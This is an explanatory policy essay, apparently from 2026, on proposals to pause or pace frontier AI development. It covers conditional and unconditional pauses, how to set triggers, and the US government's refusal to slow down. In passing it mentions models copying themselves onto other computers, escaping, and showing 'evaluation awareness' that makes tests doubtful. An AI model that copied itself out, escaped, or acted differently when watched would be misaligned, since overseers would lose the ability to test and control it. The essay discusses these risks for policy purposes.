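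No pause followed. The proposed precaution had a clear trigger but confused terms for ending it, combining a six-month period with a requirement of safety beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody had any reason to expect developers to meet that requirement within six months. If they hadn't, supporters would have had to choose between extending the pause with no clear end and letting work resume with the danger unchanged.

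The institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Existing AI products could stay in use.

The first condition places a heavy burden of proof on developers. Experts now disagree about how to measure the danger, let alone how to remove it, so the prohibition could last for decades. The statement also leaves open who would decide that a consensus existed and how many dissenters would rule one out. The second condition is political, which fits the European Commission's view in 2000 that the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. But the public could refuse a safe system or welcome a dangerous one, so this condition is useful only alongside the first.

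The prohibition's trigger is also vague. Developers train somewhat more capable general models rather than building superintelligence as a separate product, and one of these models might turn out to be far more capable than people. Regulators would need an earlier sign, such as the size of a training run or the use of AI to design its successor. Whoever chose the sign would largely determine whether the prohibition was a narrow ban or a halt to most frontier research.

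More recent appeals call for pacing AI development instead of pausing it. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* used the word in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay. If developers slow down without stopping, nobody has to agree on when they may restart. But regulators would have to judge how fast capabilities are growing, which today's tests measure poorly.

### Stop at a warning sign, or stop now?

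A *conditional* pause begins only when a model reaches an agreed level of danger. Governments might decide that a developer must stop work if its model can complete 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers, with 80 percent reliability. Work could resume once the developer had shown that the model could not escape or do serious damage. An *unconditional* pause begins now for every model above a certain size, whatever the tests show.

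Supporters of a conditional pause point out that it lets researchers study more capable models before work stops. This is an advantage if safety research on weak models reveals little about strong ones. A pause that begins after a frightening test result may also last longer, because people can see the reason for it. More people are also likely to support the rule in advance, since nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can agree to the rule and expect to lose little, because they think the pause will probably never be triggered.

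People who want to stop now reply that a conditional pause depends on too many things going right. Testers must know which abilities are dangerous, the tests must detect them in time, and governments must still be willing to act. Developers would also have to halt the work of thousands of employees and prevent theft of the model. Stopping becomes harder each year as companies grow richer, factories make more chips, and more of the economy depends on AI.

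A pause proposal can set its trigger low enough to allow for the time needed to stop. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months, and governments would need two years to negotiate and enforce a halt. The ability would double four times in those two years, so the trigger would have to be a sixteenth of the dangerous level. If governments had already signed the agreement and could enforce it within six months, the trigger could be half that level. Preparing the agreement early therefore lets developers go further before they stop, which gives both camps a reason to support early preparation.

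The calculation assumes steady growth and a known danger level. The sudden jump on AISI's Zero Energy range and the spread of evaluation awareness make both assumptions doubtful, so a simple rule of "continue until a model fails" is unsafe. A better rule would require a pause when a developer can't rule out danger, as OpenAI did for Astra in August, and would have an outside body make that judgement.

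That version comes close to an unconditional pause if no developer can rule out danger. The two proposals then differ mainly in what happens after development stops. Under a conditional pause, a developer can restart by producing specified evidence, and governments can allow safety experiments in the meantime. An unconditional pause has no route to restarting unless one is created later. This makes the conditional pause the better design, provided the trigger comes early and the agreement is ready by then. If governments won't prepare until a model fails a test, the case for stopping sooner becomes much stronger.

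### Washington's refusal to slow down

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects both kinds of pause. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. In its replacement order, the administration described earlier policies as barriers to innovation and promised to "retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, which puts laws like California's at risk.

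The administration's position did not change after the July break-in or the industry's calls for a slower pace. In late September 2026 Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The worry about falling behind China is a better argument against an American pause that China ignores than against requiring American developers to let inspectors in, because inspections would take far less time than a pause.

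The administration accepts some oversight, as long as it is voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could find a danger before it does harm, but the accord has no legal force, so a company could still release a model after an alarming audit.
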